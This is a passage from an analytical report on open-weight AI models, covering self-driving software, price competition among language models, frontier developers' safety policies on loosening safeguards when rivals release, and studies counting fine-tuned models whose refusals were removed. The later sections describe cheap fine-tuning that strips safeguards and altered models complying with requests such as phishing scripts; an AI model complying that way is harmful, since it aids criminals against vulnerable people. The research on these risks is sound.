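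Baidu's main Chinese rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, probably wrote their own driving software. Former Baidu engineers founded both companies, Pony.ai in 2016 and WeRide in 2017, and each markets its driving system as its own. Chinese robotaxi companies also increasingly supply technology to carmakers and fleet operators instead of owning the cars, and they can't charge much for software their customers could download from Baidu. Pony.ai and WeRide may still have borrowed parts of Apollo, since the licence would not require them to publish what they did with it.

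Companies that sell parcel delivery or street cleaning, by contrast, have customers who don't care who wrote the planner. White Rhino, a self-driving start-up, joined Apollo in 2020, and version 11.0 is clearly meant for such businesses. These companies have less reason to stand out by removing safety features, though they may also know less about testing those features. If the market divided this way, Apollo did little to help the leading robotaxi companies' closest rivals catch up, and any effect on safety would be mostly among small, slow vehicles.

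### Two other open driving systems

A non-profit foundation runs Autoware, so its adopters don't depend on a publisher with its own robotaxi business. In the current version, one component generates possible paths and another selects one, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. The default generator follows written rules, but a developer can switch to a neural network by changing a setting. Autoware's documentation also describes a validation step that checks the planned path and can respond to an emergency. If that check works with any generator, companies could compete on planners without changing the check. Autoware has had many faults too. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reported 17 previously unknown bugs in it, 8 of which had been confirmed by publication.

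Nvidia launched Alpamayo in January 2026 as a collection of open driving models, simulation tools and recorded data. The first model plans a path from camera images and produces a written explanation of its reasoning. Nvidia presented it mainly as a teacher model, which developers would use to train smaller models for their cars. A fault in such a model would be harder for those developers to fix than one in Apollo's planner. Kim and colleagues could edit a few lines of Apollo's code, but a developer whose small model had picked up a fault from Alpamayo would have to retrain it and test everything again.

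### The only safety record is Baidu's own

Baidu said on its website in 2024 that Apollo had covered more than 90 million km in tests and operations without a major accident that caused injury or death. The claim covers Baidu's driving, not its partners', and is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.67 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 51% chance of causing none. The total also includes test drives, in which a safety driver may have prevented crashes.

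Even a good crash record would not show that Apollo had made partners' vehicles safer, because a street sweeper that moves at 15 km/h rarely kills anyone, whatever software it runs. A useful study would compare crash rates per kilometre for sweepers or delivery vans that run Apollo with those for similar vehicles that run other software on similar streets. It would also need to record which version of Apollo each vehicle had and which of its safety checks were switched on.

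## Have open-weight models turned language models into a commodity?

The public record is better for language models than for Apollo, because sellers post their prices and marketplaces track how much customers use each model. If models were a commodity, equally capable ones would cost about the same, and customers would switch between them to save a little. A company that sold only a model would earn little more than the cost of running it.

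### Prices for equal capability

The lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year, according to Mozilla. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives a much faster fall of 9 to 900 times a year for a fixed level of performance, depending on the task. Neither figure is proof that models are a commodity, because a company whose costs fall as fast as its prices keeps its margin.

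Free weights put extra pressure on margins, because anyone who rents chips can sell access to the same model. Even so, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. DeepSeek must have expected either that other hosts couldn't undercut the new price or that enough customers would stay anyway.

A better test compares similar models on the same day. In October 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and K3.1 Pro 55, so Anthropic's customers were paying the higher price either for three more points or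 for qualities the index doesn't measure.

List prices can also be misleading, because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same task. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

### A cheap newcomer and an expensive one

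Share prices give some idea of whose profits investors thought were at risk. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models that came close to the frontier, DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July 2026.

DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview, the closest competitor on reasoning tasks, cost $15 and $60, or about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, which analysts later questioned.

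K3's list price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more, at $5 and $30, but GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open model, cost less than half as much as K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a figure that matches their list prices. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model. Running the Artificial Analysis index on K3 cost $2,437, which was 35% less than with Opus 4.8, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2.

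Taboga reports these changes in share prices:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

In Taboga's interpretation, R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI companies would need. K3's release came with no comparable claim about costs, so it meant one more good supplier at existing prices. That was worst for MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai, maker of the GLM models), because both sold open-weight models and had few other businesses. Alibaba also publishes open-weight models, but it can make money from them through its cloud and existing customers.

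Other news could explain part of these movements. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the second also coincided with a wider repricing of semiconductor shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these effects, and treats the figures as descriptions rather than estimates of what the releases caused.

The comparison is also weak because Zhipu and MiniMax weren't on the stock market in January 2025, and R1 might have hurt their shares just as badly if they had been. Zhipu's shares were also unusually fragile, because a small change in expectations can cause a very large fall at such a high valuation. CAISI (2026), in its assessment of GLM-5.2, put the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value on 17 July 2026 at $65 billion, about 620 times as much.

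### Where the profits go

Taboga argues that free weights move profits around the industry instead of eliminating them, because most customers buy a service and the weights are only one part of it. A company that downloads K3 still needs chips to run it, software that lets the model use tools and search for current information, and someone to call when it fails. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot itself had too few chips to meet demand and had to pause new subscriptions.

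Something similar happened after free software spread in the 1990s. Microsoft was initially hostile to Linux, a free operating system, but later supported it on its own cloud service and charged customers for the computing. Spolsky's argument about complements applies here too: when the model becomes cheap, the profit goes to whoever controls distribution, serving capacity or private data, or has the customer's trust.

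Private data may be the least secure of these, because a rival can train its model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation is contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

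Taboga doubts that distillation copies everything of value. If a copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The original has learned to recover from its own mistakes, but the copy was trained only on the original's answers and may be unable to recover after a departure. Taboga leaves open how long the data advantage will last.

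Use of closed models has grown even as their market share has fallen, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 0.34 trillion tokens a week there in January 2025 and 13.2 trillion in July 2026, about 39 times as many. Their share fell from 64% to 23% because the total grew even faster. The total reached 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion tokens, and the three American ones processed 19 trillion.

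However, OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market because it misses everything that customers buy directly from a developer or a cloud company. It also misses most open-model hosting. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts such models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, or about 280 trillion a week. That is nearly five times OpenRouter's weekly total in late July.

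Revenue is even more lopsided than usage, and in the opposite direction. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Moonshot's was about $300 million in June, according to a news report that Taboga cites. Yicai Global says that Chinese developers struggle to make money from their lead in traffic because foreign models remain highly competitive for the tasks that customers pay most for. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so the fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips was wrong, or at least premature.

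Frontier developers can have high revenue but thin margins, because they also spend heavily on training and chips. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models have become a commodity because each extra dollar spent on training buys a smaller advantage over open competitors. That seems right for work that last year's models could already do, since customers have many cheap options, but premature at the frontier, where Anthropic can charge twice as much as Moonshot and still find buyers.

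### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached the score of the best open model. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. R1 was 130 days behind at its release and K3 was 95. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Closed developers may have a longer lead in private, since Raschka counts only models that the public could use.

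Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, and its list of publications, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2025 estimate of three months. Those two figures don't suggest that the gap is closing. But Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), and find that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous one. Both findings could be right if open developers are copying each breakthrough faster while closed developers are making breakthroughs more often.

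CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models. Developers could not have trained on two of its tests, which may be one reason its estimate is higher. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores.

The gap also varies by task. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of work in a computer terminal, close to Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On a test that requires rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5%, while a commercial competitor scored 65.0%.

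Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, where a capable model can do a lot of harm. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that gap for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A closed developer's lead in cyber may therefore be about twice its lead in general capability, which would give it more time to test the abilities that most need testing.

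### What companies compete on

Price is the most obvious way to compete, and Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than it did for K3. K3 was the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, and customers pay twice as much to run K3.1 Pro two to three times faster.

Companies also compete by releasing new models quickly. A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Some commentators suspect that US developers keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. Whether Anthropic had held Opus 5 in reserve or hurried it out matters for safety, because a rushed model might not have gone through all its tests.

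Closed developers also try to make their products easier to use. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of tools rather than a lack of capability. Quality still matters in some kinds of work. On a test of professional tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

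A developer could also attract customers with a model that refuses less. Taboga lists caution and censorship among the ways in which equally capable models differ. British and American government testers found that K3 helped with developing exploits and with offensive cyber operations, and that its safeguards blocked neither, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Customers still wanted more of K3 than Moonshot could supply, so the weak safeguards didn't put many of them off. But the weak safeguards may not be what attracted them, since K3 was also nearly as good as the best closed models and cheaper to use.

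### Do buyers pay for safety?

Some buyers pay for security. Banks, hospitals and public authorities need to know where their data goes and whom they can hold liable if it leaks, and model weights alone don't give them a contract with anyone. In 2026 an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's CV to a stranger. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July.

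Taboga cites a study which found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times the $0.23 average for open models. The open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance, so users were paying the difference for the last 10% and everything else that came with a closed model. Their reasons for not switching included worries about trust and the costs of moving, and nobody can tell how much of the premium was for security.

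A year later, many of these customers had changed their minds. In July 2026 US companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, triple the share in January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！* by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026). The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. If these companies had been paying for security before, they weren't willing to pay that much for it. But an American company can run a Chinese model on American servers without sending data to China, so choosing one doesn't prove that the company is careless with its data.

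Mozilla's survey suggests that developers worry about security more than they act on it. Of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, almost as many as the 27% who named the cost of computing. The share ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia. Developers who had stopped using open models were no more likely to mention compliance than those who still used them, but they were more likely to mention operational problems.

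All of this evidence concerns harm to the buyer. A bank will pay to keep its customers' records private, but it has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help criminals write malware, because the bank would never ask for such help. Tsoy's firms likewise have no reason to prevent harm that costs them nothing. Competition for cautious customers could therefore make models more secure and reliable without making them harder to misuse.

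### Thinner margins and safety budgets

Suppose a developer expects $10 billion in profit but could lose all of it in an accident. A safety measure costing $100 million that lowers the chance of the accident by two percentage points saves $200 million on average, so it is worth buying. If competition cuts the expected profit to $3 billion, the same measure saves only $60 million, and the developer has a financial reason to drop it even though the accident would be just as bad for everyone else.

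A developer that is short of cash may also cut work that brings in no revenue this year, even if it would pay off later. Tsoy found that a free alternative doesn't necessarily reduce a paid provider's safety investment, but Tsoy's model leaves out both effects.

Financial pressure seems likely to be greatest on companies that sell little besides a model, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026. These companies also publish the models that other developers copy. If they cut their safety work, every developer who builds on their models starts from a worse safety baseline, whereas a cut at a closed developer mainly affects its own customers.

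K3.1 Pro is a single counterexample. Moonshot cut the model's price by a third and removed cybersecurity data from two stages of its training to prepare it for open release. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits fell from 90.5% to 81.0% after the removal. Moonshot accepted a less capable product in one respect for a kind of safety that few customers pay for. However, the model could still write most of the exploits in the test, and leaving out data may cost much less than other safety work.

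Token prices and share prices don't measure what developers spend on safety. One rough proxy is the number of companies with a written plan for managing the risks of their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated such a plan in 2025, the year that began with R1's very low prices. But a plan takes little effort to write, and most of these commitments are voluntary, so the number could rise while safety budgets fall. Changes to the plans are better evidence of how developers respond to competitors. To find out whether thinner margins reduce safety spending, researchers would need to know what each developer spent on staff and computing power for safety before and after its margins fell, and the same figures for developers whose margins didn't fall.

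## Do closed developers loosen safeguards when a comparable open model appears?

A comparable open-weight model puts pressure on a closed developer to loosen its safeguards. It may attract customers who find the safeguards annoying, and it gives the developer an argument for loosening them, because refusing a dangerous request prevents less harm if a free model will answer it.

Several companies have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as if-then commitments, in which a company applies certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a given dangerous ability. Some policies also cover what the company may do if a competitor doesn't apply such safeguards.

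### What the policies allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause on loosening safeguards. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in one of these areas if it rigorously confirms that another frontier developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce it publicly. It must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

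Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom, but this limit is weak if the rival's model is open-weight. The rival can't monitor people who run its model on their own computers, so almost any working filter on a closed service would be more protective. Most of the restraint then has to come from the condition about overall risk.

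Whether relaxing safeguards increases overall risk depends on how many people could switch to the open model. Suppose 100 people ask a closed service for dangerous help and its safeguards stop 90, so 10 succeed. If a comparable open model appears and a third of those 90 succeed with it, the total rises to 40. If the closed service then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60 people, 40 succeed there and a third of the 60 it stops succeed with the open model. The total rises to 60, so OpenAI's condition should rule out the change. Relaxing the safeguards would leave the total unchanged only if everyone the service turned away could get the same help from the open model.

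Many people who might want to misuse the largest open-weight models probably couldn't. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and altering them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops GLM.

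OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but this ordinary review doesn't require the company to stay more protective than its rivals.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a similar comparison with fewer conditions. When the company decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe enough to deploy, it may consider the capabilities and protections of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, the company regards the risk added by its own model as "likely low". The passage doesn't require the company to announce that a rival's model affected the decision.

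Google DeepMind may also judge its protection against weight theft adequate if it is at least as strong as that of similar models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so if one counts as similar, any level of security would meet this standard. Google still has commercial reasons to guard its weights.

In February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The 2026 version of the framework omits this warning from the corresponding paragraph but keeps the statement that some protections help society only if every relevant developer applies them.

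Anthropic made a bigger change. Before 2026, it had committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

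If Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors to go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

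Anthropic also promised to delay models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors near that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

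A developer that came close to Anthropic and published its weights with poor safeguards would release Anthropic from both promises. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a smaller lead leaves the leader less room for safety precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and Anthropic (2026) stresses that it remains free to do so, but that freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause.

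Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives competitors less influence over what counts as dangerous. Meta tests each new model alongside a "reference class" of comparable models, including those from other companies. But it defines its cyberattack thresholds by comparing the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's release doesn't raise them.

One exception may be Meta's Critical level, which covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe in a way that Meta can't prevent. Meta could argue that a model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophe if an open model would enable it too. Meta would gain little from this, because the model could still count as High, and Meta promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate or lower.

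It is unclear whether any company has used such a provision. OpenAI must announce any change it makes under its clause, so any use should be public. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that month to explain how the company meets legal requirements, has no competitor clause and doesn't mention any change made under the Preparedness Framework's clause. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen. Google DeepMind's comparison would be the hardest to detect, because it is one of several considerations in a routine decision.

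### How small risks add up

These policies depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing systems. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose total risk is 100, and a rule allows any release that raises it by no more than 5%. If each release adds the full 5%, the first raises the total to 105 and the second to 110.25. After ten releases, total risk is 163, although every release complied with the rule. A rule capping total risk at 120 would have stopped the fourth release, which raises the total to 121.6.

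The accumulation that Bengio and colleagues warn about is harder to reverse with open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. If a company withdraws a dangerous model it runs as a service, the risk from that model falls. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the model stays available for comparison with every later release.

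The amount each release adds varies, rather than being a fixed 5%. A tenth model that does the same as the ninth might add almost nothing, while one that makes a new kind of attack possible could add more than the first nine combined. Better defences can also lower the total between releases.

Marginal risk can mislead even when there are only two models. Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, and either one alone would raise total risk by 20%. If each company assumes the other will go ahead, each can conclude that its own release adds almost no risk. Both then release, and risk rises by at least 20%. OpenAI's clause prevents this particular mistake because the company must confirm what the rival has done, not just predict it.

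For a single decision, though, marginal risk is the right measure, because a developer can't undo what its rivals have released. If nine equally capable models are free to download, withholding a tenth model takes nothing away from criminals, but it might deprive a hospital of a model it could run on its own computers. Tse and colleagues list other benefits of openness, including safety research that needs access to the weights and better tools for defending computer networks.

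This doesn't justify a rule that approves every small increase in risk. A company can be right that its next model adds little risk even when the total is too high. A government could then require all developers to strengthen their safeguards, which no single developer can do. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

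Some companies also use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. A model released in 2026 is therefore not exempt from these thresholds because another company released something similar in 2025. Rivals' models matter later, when the company decides how much protection a dangerous model needs.

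Tse and colleagues recommend that open-weight developers set their warning levels lower than closed developers do, because they mostly can't catch misuse after release.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI had to make this kind of comparison before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because it would have no control over the models after release, it tested how dangerous the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, could become if somebody deliberately altered it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the work. The researchers examined whether the altered model would reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether it would be more dangerous than the open models already available to download.

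Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. gpt-oss also did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

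OpenAI considered marginal risk but also checked the model against its own fixed threshold. The comparison with other open models may have been less informative than it looks. Zhang notes that the best models on the biology test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If several models are close to the highest expected score, the test can't show much difference between them, even if one would be considerably more useful in a real laboratory.

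Zhang warns that marginal risk can be misleading without an agreed baseline. gpt-oss would probably have seemed to add much more risk if it had been compared with the open models of early 2024 instead of R1-0528 and Kimi K2. Developers can now use gpt-oss itself as a baseline for their next releases.

### What companies did after R1 and K3

The clearest sign of haste came from OpenAI. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Releasing a model earlier leaves less time to test it unless the testing is already finished, though Altman didn't say that OpenAI would test those models less.

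In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months for earlier models. People familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. In the framework it published that month, OpenAI explained that new reasoning techniques let it release better models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. Faster technical progress could account for some of the change, although a company can choose to release models more slowly than it makes them.

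Other changes around that time are weaker evidence of a response to R1. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks in its framework, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to protect its weights from a narrower range of insiders, because it thought the excluded insiders added little to the risks in question. Neither company cited competition as the reason. Anthropic had also lengthened the maximum interval between its full safety assessments from three months to six in October 2024, before R1 existed, saying the shorter interval had made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

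Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3 is also weak evidence of haste. Developing such a model takes far longer than a few days, so K3's release could at most have sped up the final steps.

Meta also acted soon after K3. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. K3 might have affected the timing but not the original plan, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already reported in April that Meta intended to open versions of its new models once it had made sure they didn't add new levels of safety risk.

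Companies also became more careful in some respects. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Zhang reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI also delayed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Altman announced the delay on X on 11 July 2025, the week before the planned launch, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Moonshot released Kimi K2, a comparable open model, at about the same time. Contrary to what the racing hypothesis predicts, OpenAI waited, which gave Kimi K2 longer to attract users.

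The models came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. A delay that short probably did OpenAI little harm, so it is weak evidence that the company would give up a lead for safety. The release was also open, so OpenAI couldn't correct it afterwards. The company might be less willing to delay a closed model, whose safeguards it can still improve after launch.

Companies have good reasons to publicise delays and keep quiet about shortened tests. The Financial Times learned about OpenAI's shorter tests from people who knew about them, whereas Altman announced the gpt-oss delay publicly. So the public record probably makes closed developers look more careful than they are.

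### Was the pressure from open models or closed rivals?

Most of this evidence doesn't show whether developers were responding to open or closed competitors. The Financial Times named Google and xAI as OpenAI's competitors, along with Meta, which was publishing its models' weights at the time. OpenAI's clause applies to any frontier developer, open or closed, and Anthropic's explanation for its new policy doesn't name a rival. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* attributed the change to a closed competitor.

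Closed developers can also weaken each other's commitments when no open model is involved. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises nobody will keep. But it also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

An open-weight model without effective safeguards can take customers from a closed developer, which gives the developer a reason to hurry. It also makes dangerous help freely available, which gives the developer a reason to think its own safeguards have become less useful. A closed rival usually gives only the first reason, because one with good safeguards doesn't make dangerous help freely available.

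A developer that shortens all its testing could be responding to any competitor, but one that relaxes safeguards only in the areas where open models have caught up is more likely to be responding to open models. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, so a developer responding mainly to them should keep its cyber safeguards longer than its other restrictions. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos fits that pattern, but a company worried about cyberattacks might have done the same even if open models didn't exist.

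Altman's post is the best evidence that open models in particular affect closed developers, because he wrote it in direct response to R1. It shows that an open model could make a closed developer hurry. None of the other cases shows a company removing a specific safeguard because an open model had made it less useful.

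## How often are safeguards removed from open-weight models?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change what it refuses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough further training can undo the safeguards inside any model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that in 2024 a research team spent less than $200 removing most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model. Training methods that make safeguards harder to remove may raise that cost. At $200, though, trained refusals don't count towards the floor in the race model, because any developer who would gain by removing them can afford to.

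### Weakening safeguards by accident

Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing such damage, describes an early experiment on a frontier model. Researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, and it then complied with harmful requests more often. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that a model's refusals depend on a small share of its weights, so training it for another purpose can disturb them.

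A company that fine-tunes a model to read invoices will probably test it on invoices. The company may never test how the model responds to requests for help with a crime, so it won't notice that the model has become more likely to comply.

Nobody knows how often safeguards are removed from open-weight models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured the loss of safety in fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. Its main sample contained only 14 small models, some of them chosen because people had made them unsafe on purpose, so it can't show how common accidental damage is.

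Fine-tuning could have accidentally weakened the refusals of many open-weight models, because people adapt these models so often. By August 2026, Hugging Face had 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Constellation Research. If fine-tuning had weakened the refusals of one in ten, that would be about 15,000 models, more than any study has found with safeguards removed on purpose. The true number could be much lower, since many of the 151,448 are compressed copies that nobody has retrained.

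### Counting the altered models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of deliberately altered models. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages with the files for a model or dataset) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched mainly by keyword in English, Chinese and Japanese, and also included everything published by 15 accounts known for altered models. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates it found.

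GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates as irrelevant. It classified 3,471 as original models from which somebody had intentionally removed safeguards, and 8,164 as repackaged copies of such models, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The remaining 725 were either harmful training datasets or blends of several models.

Through October 2025, people published about 89 altered originals a month. In November a free program that automated the work came into use, and over the next four and a half months the average was about 338. The program accounts for only part of the increase. People used it for 54% of the originals published in early 2026, and the roughly 155 a month made in other ways still well exceeded the earlier average. The number of accounts that had published an original rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

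Copying is more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so its altered models are a by-product of a general conversion service. Another, which made 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that these models are still in circulation because other people have copied them. Comma.ai can ban an openpilot fork from its servers, but an altered language model doesn't need any service from its original publisher.

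Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to September 2025. This count is only partly independent of the 10a Labs count, because both studies searched the same platform with similar keywords and must have found many of the same models. Sokhansanj also tested whether the alterations worked by giving 50 unsafe requests, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones.

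Compliance varied between models. One of the unaltered models, a small one published by DeepSeek, already complied with 39% of the requests, so it was a poor baseline. Sokhansanj chose the 20 altered models partly because they appeared to be modified, so they weren't a random sample. The test shows that removal usually works, but not that all 8,608 repositories contain unsafe models.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure of 11,598 "uncensored" models, which includes models that never had safeguards. Three models from the French company Mistral account for about a quarter of the downloads in that study. Mistral had published them with few safeguards, so people who wanted an unrestricted model had little to remove.

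### A small share of what?

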